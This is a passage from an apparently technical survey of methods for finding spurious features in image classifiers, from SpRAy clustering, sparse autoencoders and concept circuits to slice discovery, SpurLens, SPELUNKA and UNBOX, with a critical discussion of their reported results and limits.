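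The researchers trained a new ResNet-18 on each version. On Squares with two rare groups, the network was right 97.5% of the time on validation images with the same correlation, but only 51.1% on a test set with equal groups. It was therefore relying almost entirely on the background, which a good search should have found.

SpRAy had to determine whether each image contained the feature. The table gives the share of images that it correctly placed in a rare group.

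| Dataset | Spurious feature | Two rare groups | One rare group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background brightness | 100% and 82% | 100% |
| CelebA Smiling | Watermark opacity | 20% and 58% | No usable labels |
| CelebA Blond | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Camelyon17 | Colour from the hospital | 73% in one class, none in the other | 82% |
| Follicles | Follicle size | 76% and 63% | Not made |

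The 20% for CelebA Smiling means that only six of the 30 unsmiling portraits in SpRAy's bold-watermark cluster belonged there. Those six were most of the ten that existed, but a person looking through the cluster would mainly have seen wrong images.

Even these figures are a best case. Standard clustering programs almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and marked the clusters by hand. They also tried many settings, including which network layer to take the relevance values from. A middle layer worked best for Squares, and usually one of the last two for the other datasets. They knew what feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have obtained the same results. Clear heatmaps did not reliably indicate good clusters, since some of the best clusters came from heatmaps that looked poor.

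Delzer and Bender attribute the failures to complex features and very small groups. Gender shows in beards, make-up, hair and face shape, so no single pattern marks it on a heatmap. The watermark was in every portrait and only its opacity varied, which is harder to detect than a tag that is either present or absent. Ten images that differ in many other ways may also be too few to form a cluster.

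Group size can't be the whole explanation. In the evenly split class of Camelyon17, with 250 images of each kind, only about two-thirds of the labels were right, compared with half for guessing. In the evenly split class of Squares, about 99% were right. This comparison is closer to the hummingbird case, where a few hundred training images show a feeder, and it suggests that SpRAy can fail on a subtle feature even when that feature is common.

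Another possible reason the clusters didn't follow gender is that the networks only partly used it. SpRAy groups images by the evidence the model uses, and the networks trained on CelebA Blond relied on gender less than the Squares networks relied on the background. Even with two rare groups, their average accuracy across the four groups was 72.7%. This doesn't explain the result for the watermark, which the smile classifiers relied on heavily.

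Some of the clusters formed around features that the researchers hadn't planted. In Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital had a black bar across them, all of which happened to show healthy tissue. In CelebA Blond, images often grouped by background colour. These clusters are errors if the goal is to label gender, but candidates, possibly good ones, if the goal is to find unknown spurious features. Delzer and Bender had no labels to test them with, so the study is a better test of SpRAy as a labelling tool than as a search tool.

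Poor labels matter when correcting a model, because many correction methods need to know which images contain the spurious feature. On CelebA Smiling with two rare groups, one such method raised average group accuracy from 51.3% to 68.7% with the true labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's labels. A method based on counterfactual images, which doesn't need these labels, reached 79.6%.

### Sparse autoencoders for images

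Clustering assigns each image to one group, even if the image contains a feeder, a flower and a watermark. A sparse autoencoder can represent all three, because it describes the model's activity as a sum of separate features. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to vision transformers in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. These networks divide an image into small patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers, which every layer updates.

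In one of their experiments the model was CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions. For each patch, the autoencoder takes the list x of 768 numbers from a late layer and computes a much longer list f, with 24,576 entries:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. A second set of weights then tries to rebuild the original list:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the values in f. The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing x, and the second pushes most of f to zero, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Each entry of f corresponds to one direction in the model's activations. To interpret an entry, a person looks at the patches where it is highest, as with the neurons in Salient ImageNet.

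There is fairly good evidence that these features are easier to read than neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers and 16 non-specialists rated features and neurons without knowing which was which, and both groups found the features more interpretable in every layer. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with three other ways of splitting up a model's activity, including ordinary principal component analysis (PCA). The sparse features matched the labelled contents of everyday scenes better on almost every measure. The comparison didn't include neural PCA, so it doesn't show whether neural PCA or sparse autoencoders would find more spurious features.

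Like a neuron, a sparse feature can be a candidate. *BlueGlass* (2025) examined an object detector, a model that marks and names objects in a picture. One of the detector's sparse features responded to hands and was associated with predictions of "knife" and "cell phone", sometimes when neither object was there. This suggests that the detector uses the hand as evidence, but a feature that is active during a mistake hasn't necessarily caused it.

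### Suppressing a feature

Stevens and colleagues test whether a feature affects the prediction by changing its value inside the model and running the rest of the network on the changed value.

1. Compute the sparse features f for every patch, and the rebuilt activity x̂.
2. Record the error e = x − x̂, which is whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.
3. Lower the chosen feature in f.
4. Rebuild the activity from the altered features and add e back.
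5. Pass the result through the remaining layers and compare the new prediction with the old one.

Adding the error back ensures that the prediction doesn't change merely because the autoencoder is imperfect. But any part of the feature left in the error isn't removed, so the test may underestimate how much the model relies on that feature.

In one picture, CLIP's features identified a blue jay, and the autoencoder had a feature for blue feathers. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In a beach scene, they suppressed a "sand" feature of DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions. The labels for the sandy areas changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels for the rest of the scene mostly stayed the same.

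This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because it shows that changing the model's activity along one direction changes the output. A person must still judge from example images whether that direction stands for blue feathers and nothing else. The altered activity may also be unlike anything a real photograph would produce. Both examples concern core features, so they demonstrate the test without finding anything spurious. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that choosing which feature to suppress still takes manual exploration, and they support the method mainly with individual examples.

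### Concept circuits

When there are tens of thousands of features, exploring them by hand becomes the main obstacle. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026), Chen, Li and Peng proposed a rule that picks out the spurious ones automatically. The rule depends on knowing how features influence one another, which they read from a cross-layer transcoder.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one layer. A transcoder imitates the computation that turns one layer's activity into the next. In a vision transformer, part of each layer moves information between patches, and another part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each patch separately. A cross-layer transcoder learns to predict the output of every MLP from sparse features, which Chen and colleagues call concepts:

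zˡ = φ(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = W_dec¹→ˡ z¹ + W_dec²→ˡ z² + … + W_decˡ→ˡ zˡ

Here xˡ is the input to the MLP in layer l, φ sets small values to zero, zˡ holds the concepts of that layer, and ŷˡ is the predicted output. A concept in layer 2 can contribute directly to layer 9. The weights stay fixed after training, so researchers can read the links between concepts without running the model on each image.

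The method uses these links as follows.

1. **Raw weight.** Each concept adds a certain pattern to later layers, and each later concept responds to a certain pattern. The raw weight from concept s to concept t measures how well these match. It is the sum of the decoder vectors of s over the layers in between, multiplied entry by entry with the encoder vector of t and added up.
2. **Edge weight.** Two concepts may have a large raw weight even though they are almost never active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the raw weight by the share of cases in which both are active.
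3. **Target.** For a given class, they choose the concept that has the most influence on the class's logit.
4. **Reference images.** They collect images of the class from ImageNet and from two other labelled collections, LVIS and Visual Genome, and count how often each concept is active together with the target.
5. **Flag.** A concept with a high edge weight that is seldom active with the target counts as spurious. If both figures are high, it counts as causal. If it is often active with the target but has a low edge weight, it counts as non-discriminative, meaning that the model doesn't use it to tell the class apart.

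The invented numbers below show the rule at work for "hummingbird". For simplicity, the same images supply both co-activation figures.

| Concept | Raw weight | Active with target | Edge weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long bill | 4 | 80% | 3.2 | Causal |
| Feeder | 10 | 15% | 1.5 | Spurious |
| Green blur | 0.2 | 70% | 0.14 | Non-discriminative |
| Metal grille | 3 | 0.1% | 0.003 | Ignored |

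The example also shows that the rule's two requirements partly conflict. A spurious concept must have a high edge weight and a low co-activation rate, but the edge weight has already been multiplied by a co-activation rate. The feeder meets both requirements only because its raw weight is so large. A rare feature with a moderate raw weight would look unimportant.

Chen and colleagues applied the rule to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The rule flagged graffiti for the class "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had found both in other networks in 2022, using a very different method.

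To test whether the edge weights are meaningful, the researchers took 50 random ImageNet classes and ablated the ten concepts with the highest edge weights for each, replacing their values with averages to remove information about the image. For comparison, they also ablated random concepts and the top ten chosen by raw weight or by co-activation alone. DINO in the table is the predecessor of DINOv2.

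| Model | Accuracy before | Random concepts | Raw weight only | Co-activation only | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Ablating the ten concepts with the highest edge weights reduced accuracy the most in all three models, so multiplying the two quantities identifies important concepts better than using either alone. The effect was much smaller in DINO than in CLIP. CLIP's accuracy also rose by six points when random concepts were ablated, so differences of that size may mean little. More importantly, the experiment tests whether strongly linked concepts matter, and most of these may be core features such as bills and wheels, so it doesn't establish that the concepts flagged as spurious are spurious.

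In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds usually appear in front of water, and a classifier built on CLIP recognised only 48% of waterbirds on land. Chen and colleagues found the concepts that were important in pictures with one type of background but not the other, and ablated them. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Ablating random active concepts instead lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%. This is good evidence that the concepts they selected carried background information that the classifier used. But the researchers started with images sorted by background, so they already knew the spurious feature.

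### Whether the rule works without human knowledge

Chen and colleagues believe theirs is the first work to try to uncover spurious correlations without domain knowledge. Neural PCA had already found the feeder without a list of candidate features. A year before their work, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used sparse features to look for spurious correlations in ImageNet classifiers, with people choosing what to edit. Chen and colleagues' method is new in using a count of co-occurrences, instead of a person's judgment, to decide whether a feature belongs to the object.

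That count depends on the reference images, which people chose and labelled. If the images came mostly from gardens with feeders, the feeder feature would often be active alongside the target and would count as causal under the rule. Combining three collections makes this error less likely, but one of them is ImageNet, the source of the correlation that the search is meant to expose.

Rarity is also a poor test of whether something is part of the object. Black swans are nearly always photographed on water. If a model relied on the water, the concept would have a high edge weight and a high co-activation rate, so the rule would label it causal even though water isn't part of a swan. Conversely, a hummingbird's spread tail is part of the bird but may be visible in few pictures, so the rule could flag a model that used it. The rule works best for features like graffiti, which are common enough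 for the model to learn but absent from most pictures of the object. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people are still needed to say what a concept represents. They also caution that the circuits don't fully capture causal relations and reflect the movement of information between patches only indirectly.

The two recovered pairs were already known, so they show that the rule can find prominent cases, but not how many others it misses or how many of its flags are wrong. Many flags could be wrong, because the rule has about 74,000 concepts to consider for every class (6,144 in each of 12 layers). If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, a person would have to sort through about 74 false candidates per class to find the feeder.

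## Starting from errors, captions and language models

Searching a network's neurons, components or sparse features gives candidates identified only by number, so a person has to work out what each one shows. Other methods start from the model's mistakes, from captions, or from a language model's descriptions of an object's usual surroundings. They produce candidates in words, and most don't need access to the network's weights.

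### Slice discovery

A slice is a subset of images that share an attribute and on which a model does worse than average. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and some classifiers have learned to rely on the drain. These classifiers often make mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be life-threatening.

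Slice discovery tries to find such groups when nobody has labelled the attribute. Domino does this in three steps.

1. **Embed.** A model such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It does the same for text, so a picture of a drain and the words "chest drain" should get similar lists.
2. **Slice.** A clustering program groups images that look alike and that the classifier gets wrong in the same way.
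3. **Describe.** The program compares each group with the embeddings of many phrases and reports the closest ones.

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, write out the clustering rule. An image's fit to slice j is

P(slice j) × P(embedding | slice j) × [P(true label | slice j) × P(predicted label | slice j)]^γ

The embedding term favours images that look like the rest of the slice. The terms in square brackets favour images with the same true label and the same prediction, such as images labelled "collapsed lung" but predicted "healthy". A larger γ gives more weight to the type of error and less to appearance.

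Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each test, a model did worse on a known slice of the data. Only some of the tests involved a correlation; in the others, the slice was rare or badly labelled. Domino identified the slice in only 36% of the tests, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and it produced the slice's exact name in 35%.

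Domino can only choose from phrases that someone has supplied. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, avoid this with a method called Bias-to-Text. They caption the images of a class that the model gets wrong, extract the common words, and use CLIP to score each word:

score = mean similarity to the misclassified images − mean similarity to the correctly classified images

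For waterbirds, "species" scored close to zero because it fits both groups, while "bamboo" scored 2.85 because the classifier often misclassified waterbirds in front of bamboo. In ImageNet, the word "flower" described images of ants that a classifier had labelled "bee".

These keywords take some interpretation. The flower is the feature that pushes the prediction towards "bee". But for a classifier of blond hair, the keyword was "man", while the classifier relied on the appearance of a woman. Kim and colleagues note that the keywords technically name the opposite of the biased concept. Photos of wardrobes from low-income countries produced the keyword "cave" because the photos were dark. Some errors also came from wrong labels, since many bees in ImageNet are labelled "fly".

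*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) deliberately makes a model worse before searching for slices. It trains the model with a strong penalty on large weights, which pushes it towards a simple rule such as "sky means aeroplane". The model then confidently misclassifies exceptions such as chickens in the air, which makes them easier to group. The paper measures success by Precision@10, the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered slice that belong to the true slice. On NICO++, which shows objects in various settings, each of six classes had five rare settings to find. In the version with the strongest correlation, FACTS scored 0.62 and Domino scored 0.27. The two methods scored the same on the simpler Waterbirds and CelebA datasets.

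### Slices built from concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, May 2026) criticizes earlier methods because a caption from a separate model may describe the misclassified images accurately without explaining why the classifier failed on them. Its own method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predict the class from that list alone.

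1. **Find the concepts behind the errors.** For each misclassified image, the researchers set one concept at a time to absent and then to present, and measure how much the class probabilities change. If c is the probability the network gave the concept, the concept's score is (1 − c) × (change when absent) + c × (change when present). They keep the highest-scoring concepts for each class.
2. **Group the errors.** They cluster the misclassified images by the network's logits for those concepts. Two extra terms in the clustering favour groups whose members share both the true concepts and the predicted ones.
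3. **Explain each group.** They change each concept again and measure how much this alters an image's membership of the group. The concepts with the largest effect become the explanation, together with whether the network predicted them correctly.

The score in step 1 can be low for a concept the network is confidently wrong about, even if that mistake caused the error. Suppose the network wrongly gives a concept a probability of 0.99. Setting the concept to present changes almost nothing, and the large change from setting it to absent has a weight of only 0.01.

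Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known slices. MetaShift contains cats, usually indoors, and dogs, usually outdoors. MNIST-Sum contains pairs of handwritten digits that the network has to add up, and most pairs of ones are coloured red. Each cell below gives Precision@10 and then purity, the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the true slice. The figures are for networks that learned the concepts before the classes.

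| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

Two other methods, Spotlight and ordinary K-means clustering, never exceeded 0.21 on Precision@10. Purity separates the methods more clearly. On Waterbirds, most of Domino's top ten images were correct, but only 17% of the images in its full slice were.

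The comparison favours CB-SLICE because the spurious feature was already one of the labelled concepts in all four datasets. For example, Konforti and colleagues added the background to the 112 bird-part concepts for Waterbirds, and "red" to the digit concepts for MNIST-Sum. The results show that the method can pick the right feature from a list that contains it. CB-SLICE could not have named the background if nobody had labelled it. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on complete and accurate concept labels.

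With good labels, the explanations can be more specific than a keyword. One slice contained landbirds on water that the network had called waterbirds. The mistake probably came from the combination of size and background rather than the background alone, since the network classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In this slice it had also wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the birds with that label in the dataset are waterbirds.

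Scores also vary widely with the test set. Yenamandra and colleagues measured a Precision@10 of 1.0 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 on an ordinary network and 0.72 on the network in the table. Part of the difference may come from the images used for the search. The official Waterbirds validation set doesn't have the training set's correlation, so it contains many exceptions to it. Konforti and colleagues replaced it with images drawn from the training set, because someone looking for an unknown feature would not have a balanced set.

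Medical images are harder. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays in which medical devices were correlated with the label. Using images alone, a version of Domino reached a Precision@10 of 0.57. Adding the information stored with each scan, such as the viewing angle, gave the best result, 0.64. Taking all misclassified images gave 0.47. The slices were impure, but the words that distinguished them included "tube" and "line" in every version of the test, so the description was more reliable than the grouping.

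### Features that cause no errors

Slice discovery will tend to miss a spurious feature that causes few errors on the test set, such as the feeder in the invented example of Model B. Model B misses 100 of the 1,000 hummingbird pictures in its dataset. Feeders appear in 9% of the pictures it misses and 32% of those it recognises, so a search for words that are common among the errors would pass over "feeder". At best, it might find a group that a person could describe as "hummingbirds away from feeders", but captions rarely mention what is missing from a picture.

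The other sign that a model relies on feeders would be that it labels feeders with no bird "hummingbird". Model B makes this error four times, in addition to about 20 other false reports of hummingbirds. The real ImageNet excludes pictures of feeders alone, so this error would probably not occur there.

Singla and Feizi make this objection to Barlow, a method that Singla had helped to develop. Barlow, from *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), uses the neurons of a robust ResNet-50 to describe images. It selects the neurons with the most mutual information with failure, meaning those whose values are most informative about whether the classifier is wrong. It then splits the images by those values with a decision tree and reports the branch where errors are concentrated. If the classifier gets every image right, the mutual information is zero for every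 neuron. This is why Salient ImageNet ranks neurons by their contribution to the class score instead.

The training set has more images and more errors to study, and Barlow used it for ImageNet. But a large network can memorise the exceptions in its training data. On NICO++, Yenamandra and colleagues found that an ordinary network's training accuracy differed by only 0.001 between images that followed the correlation and images that broke it. The difference was 0.23 for their deliberately biased network.

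Training a biased network partly answers the objection, because it reveals exceptions that the original network classifies correctly. But the biased network shows what a network could learn from the data, and the original may rely on the feature much less. The method also needs some exceptions in the data. If every hummingbird picture contained a feeder, and no other picture did, the biased network would make no errors either.

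### Asking a language model for candidates

Hosseini and colleagues start with a list of things that usually appear near an object, rather than by collecting errors. Their method, SpurLens, measures the spurious gap for each one.

1. **Propose.** They ask GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, for 32 objects or background elements that commonly appear in pictures of the target object.
2. **Filter.** They remove duplicates and ask GPT-4 further questions about each candidate. It must be able to exist without the object, must not be part of it, and must not accompany almost every example of it. They also drop candidates that a detector would struggle to find, such as sunlight.
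3. **Rank.** OWLv2, a detector that searches for anything named in text, looks for each candidate in every image. An image's score is the detector's highest confidence that the candidate is present, or zero if it finds nothing.
4. **Question the model.** They take the K images with the highest scores and the K with the lowest, and ask the vision-language model whether it sees the target object. They use three wordings of the question and average the answers. K is 50 for ImageNet and 100 for COCO.
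5. **Keep the largest gap.** They calculate the spurious gap between the high-scoring and low-scoring images, and keep the candidate with the largest one.

The procedure runs once on pictures with the object and once on pictures without it, which gives both kinds of gap. For the model LLaVA and the object "bird", the candidate that caused the most false detections was "feeder".

The July 2026 version of the study covers five models. Each table cell gives the percentage of "yes" answers with the strongest feature present and then without it. HardImageNet is a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious features. The ImageNet columns use the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet.

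| Model | Recognition, HardImageNet | Recognition, ImageNet | Recognition, COCO | False detection, ImageNet | False detection, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 99.3 / 93.4 | 98.4 / 91.7 | 95.3 / 80.1 | 12.1 / 0.5 | 13.5 / 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 98.0 / 88.2 | 97.0 / 83.3 | 96.9 / 86.4 | 18.8 / 1.9 | 6.8 / 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 93.1 / 78.1 | 90.6 / 72.9 | 95.0 / 80.0 | 9.0 / 0.5 | 18.1 / 3.8 |
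| LLaVA-v1.6 | 96.0 / 82.8 | 93.0 / 77.3 | 95.6 / 79.6 | 18.4 / 1.0 | 21.8 / 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 / 82.4 | 95.7 / 83.8 | 88.0 / 67.6 | 5.2 / 0.2 | 11.2 / 1.4 |

GPT-4o-mini has the largest recognition gap, 20.4 points on COCO. On ImageNet, it rarely makes false detections even when the spurious feature is present, but it makes them 26 times as often as when the feature is absent. Qwen3.5 has a smaller gap than the older Qwen2-VL on COCO but a larger one on both ImageNet sets. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models. All five models are small, and the newest dates from February 2026, so the results may not hold for the strongest models available now.

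Keeping the largest of many gaps also raises the averages, since some candidates will show a gap by chance. The researchers compared the gaps with a random baseline and concluded that they were statistically significant. The gaps also shrink as K grows and begin to level off around 60, so the ImageNet figures may be slightly too high.

Some detections counted as false could also be correct, because a picture may contain an object that nobody labelled. The COCO results exclude keyboards, dining tables and sports balls for this reason. The same problem could occur in ImageNet, where each picture has only one label. It could be more common in pictures with the feature, because they are more likely to contain the object.

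The ranking depends on the detector, which might have spurious features of its own. To check the detector, people looked at the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images for 20 COCO classes and 25 ImageNet classes. They agreed with it 92.5% of the time on COCO and 89.4% on ImageNet. Most disagreements were about images where the detector had reported the feature, and agreement on those images fell to 84% on ImageNet. The disagreements seem to have little effect on the gaps. When people labelled the feature themselves for 20 pairs of objects and features, the new gaps had a correlation of 0.988 with the original ones.

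The list of candidates is less reliable. Hosseini and colleagues repeated the first step with two other language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B. Between 62% and 69% of the new suggestions were closely related to one of GPT-4's, which the researchers consider substantial overlap. But about a third had no close counterpart, so using a different language model would mean testing a noticeably different set of features.

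The filters also remove some plausible spurious features. One filter's prompt to GPT-4 uses a train and a railroad as an example of two inseparable things, so SpurLens would probably not test whether a model relies on tracks to recognise trains. The researchers accept this kind of loss because they designed SpurLens to find strong features reliably, without trying to find them all.

They left CelebA and Waterbirds out of their main results because those datasets test classifiers trained on them. Qwen2-VL, which was not trained for the task, recognised blond hair in 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women, so the correlation between blond hair and gender, the best-known example in slice discovery, hardly affects it. It still has difficulty with Waterbirds, where it recognised 94.6% of waterbirds on water but 81.4% of those on land.

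### Counting words in captions

Slice discovery needs correct labels, and SpurLens needs information about which images contain the object. Neither works well for an image search, where a query such as "good person" has no correct answer. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method that needs no labels of this kind.

One method starts with images of one subject, such as faces, and uses a model to caption each one. A language model then extracts the things each caption mentions, such as "smiling" or "white shirt", and a clustering program merges words with the same meaning. Next, the vision-language model under study ranks all the images by how well they match a query. If "smiling" is more common in the top-ranked images than in the whole set, the model may associate smiling with the query. The researchers resample the images 1,000 times and keep only differences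 in frequency whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. When they ranked faces for the word "good", smiling people were overrepresented at the top.

The captioning model makes mistakes, and it may notice some things more often than others. Parent and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the direction of a shift, under certain assumptions. Suppose that the captioner mentions a feeder in a share α of the images that contain one, and in a share β of those that don't. If a share p of the images really contain a feeder, the expected share of captions that mention one is

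αp + β(1 − p) = β + (α − β)p

The same formula applies to the top-ranked images and to the whole set. Subtracting one from the other removes the first β:

observed shift = (α − β) × (true share in the top images − true share in the whole set)

If the captioner is better than chance, its true-positive rate α is larger than its false-positive rate β, so the observed shift has the same sign as the true one. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a true shift of 0.20 becomes an observed shift of (0.6 − 0.1) × 0.20 = 0.10.

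The subtraction works only if α and β are the same in both sets of images. The proof assumes they are, but they may not be, because top-ranked images are often clear, typical pictures of the subject, and a captioner may mention the background less when the subject fills the frame. The invented cases below keep β at 0.1 and change only the true share and α.

| Case | True share, whole set and top | α, whole set and top | Share of captions, whole set and top | Observed shift |
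|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates | 0.30 and 0.50 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.25 and 0.35 | +0.10 |
| Captioner notices more in top images | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.25 and 0.31 | +0.06 |
| Captioner notices less in top images | 0.30 and 0.35 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.25 and 0.205 | −0.045 |

In the second case, the method reports a shift where none exists, and 0.06 is above the 0.05 threshold that Parent and colleagues normally use. In the third case, the sign is wrong. A large collection of images would not correct either error. A person could check the assumption by labelling a sample from each set and comparing the captioner's error rates.

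The proof also concerns averages, and small samples vary. A second result guarantees the sign only when (α − β) times the true shift is larger than

ε = √(½ × (1/k + 1/n) × ln(4/δ))

where k is the number of top images, n is the size of the whole set, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For the top 100 of 2,000 images and a 5% chance of failure, ε is about 0.15. The observed shift of 0.10 in the example would fall short of the guarantee, which would need about 250 top images. Many of the shifts the researchers report are between 0.05 and 0.19, so the evidence for them comes mostly from resampling and from experiments.

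In one of those experiments, Parent and colleagues turned half of a set of television pictures grey and had CLIP rank them for the query "expensive". None of the top 20 pictures was grey, and the method identified "black-and-white" as the largest shift. When they removed the "black-and-white" direction from the query's embedding, grey pictures became about as common at the top as in the whole set. This is good evidence that the method can find a strong association and that CLIP was using it. In another experiment, 14 of 15 shifts found in one collection of faces went the same way in a second.

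The researchers also tested whether the words could predict which images a CLIP model would rank in the top 5%. Using 16 words per query, they could tell a top image from another image 93% of the time on average, better than adapted versions of Domino and other methods. But this result doesn't show that the words name spurious features, since a word such as "necklace" may predict a high rank for "jewelry" because a necklace is jewelry. Parent and colleagues note that the method measures frequency, not whether an association is harmful or relevant.

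### Searching with output probabilities alone

*UNBOX*, from March 2026, needs only a classifier's output probabilities, whereas all the methods described above need a collection of images. It starts with a prompt such as "a picture of a random object" and repeats the following steps.

1. An image generator draws the prompt, and the classifier returns its probability for the target class.
2. The program compares the probability with a running average of earlier ones and turns the result into an instruction. If the probability is rising but still very low, for example, the instruction suggests large changes to the subject or setting.
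3. One language model suggests how to change the prompt, and another rewrites it in at most 20 words.
4. When a prompt scores well, the program splits it into single words, draws a picture for each word alone, and stores the words with the highest probabilities.

The last step is useful because image generators add things the prompt doesn't mention. A picture generated from the word "snorkel" will probably contain water, so a high score for it is weak evidence that the classifier relies on water. A high snorkel score for a picture generated from the word "water" is better evidence, because that picture is less likely to contain a snorkel. For a ResNet-50, the search associated "snorkel" with water, waves and marine animals. For a vision transformer, scenes of people typing activated the class "space bar" even when the key wasn't visible. However, a prompt counts as high-scoring once the probability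 passes 0.01, so a word on the list may be far from enough to trigger the prediction.

To test the words, the researchers used them to sort the training images of Waterbirds and CelebA into groups, then trained new classifiers to do well on every group. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst group rose from 62.6% to 88.6%, compared with 89.9% when the true groups were known. On CelebA, it rose from 47.7% to 90.0%, the same as with the true groups. The words described the spurious features well enough to correct for them. It helped that the search began with "a picture of a bird" for Waterbirds and that both datasets have one dominant spurious feature.

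*UNBOX* performs poorly on features that are hard to put into words. For example, ImageNet pictures of the class "howler monkey" are full of dense foliage with subtle shapes and textures. Small changes to the prompt hardly affected the probability for this class, and the search went back and forth without settling. *UNBOX* is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per step on two high-end processors. A full search of 1,000 steps takes about four hours for one class, although many searches may stop early.

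### What each search can propose

This problem did not arise with GPT-4, whose suggestions to SpurLens for the howler monkey included foliage, underbrush and tree branches. These suggestions required only knowledge of where the monkeys live. But GPT-4 can suggest only what people would expect to find near an object, so it would be unlikely to suggest the blue padding that a network had used to recognise aeroplanes, or the source tag on the horse pictures, since both came from the way a particular dataset was made.

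| Starting point | What the search needs | What it can propose | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of errors | Labelled images and predictions | Attributes that many errors share | Features that cause few errors in those images |
| Errors in predicted concepts | Images labelled with concepts | Single concepts and combinations of them | Anything not on the list of concepts |
| A language model's suggestions | Images known to contain or lack the object | Familiar objects and surroundings | Accidents of the dataset, and things a detector can't find |
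| Words in captions | Images of one subject | Anything the captioner mentions | Details that captions leave out |
| Prompts refined by probability | The classifier's outputs | Anything that can be named and drawn | Textures and subtle patterns |

Searches inside the network can find a feature without a description of it in words, so they can return patterns that all five of these methods would miss.

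Features that accompany nearly every example of an object, such as the water around black swans, are difficult to find with most of the methods in the table. A classifier that relied on the water would make few errors on swan pictures, leaving few for slice discovery to analyze. GPT-4 would probably suggest water, but the filter against things that accompany almost every example could remove it. If 98% of the swan pictures contained water, its share among the top-ranked images could be at most two percentage points higher, which is below SPELUNKA's usual threshold. *UNBOX* has a better chance because it doesn't use existing pictures of swans. If a picture of empty water raised the probability of "black swan", the search could find it.

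## Deciding whether a candidate belongs to the object

A network gives a positive weight to any feature that helped it predict the label in training, whether a bird's wing or a feeder, so the weights don't show which features belong to the object. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) describes a single neuron, probably one that responds to mountains, that is important for six classes. People judged the mountain to be part of the object for "mountains", "valley" and "volcano", but not for "alpine ibex", "marmot" or "ski". The neuron responds to the same thing in all six classes, so distinguishing them requires knowing what the labels mean, and that knowledge has to come from outside the network.

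### How people labelled ImageNet's features

Singla and Feizi asked paid workers on Mechanical Turk to decide whether the region highlighted for a neuron was part of the main object, some other object, or the background, and to give a reason. Workers saw the neuron's most activating images, heatmaps and feature attacks next to the class's name, definition, Wikipedia links and three photographs. Five workers judged each neuron, and the neuron counted as spurious if at least three chose "other object" or "background".

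The workers earned 10 cents per task and about $8 an hour, which implies roughly 45 seconds per judgment. In their written reasons, they used the word "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times, and "amplified", which referred to the feature attacks, only 29 times. This fits the instructions, which told workers to use the feature attacks only when a heatmap covered several objects. A misleading heatmap could therefore easily produce a wrong label.

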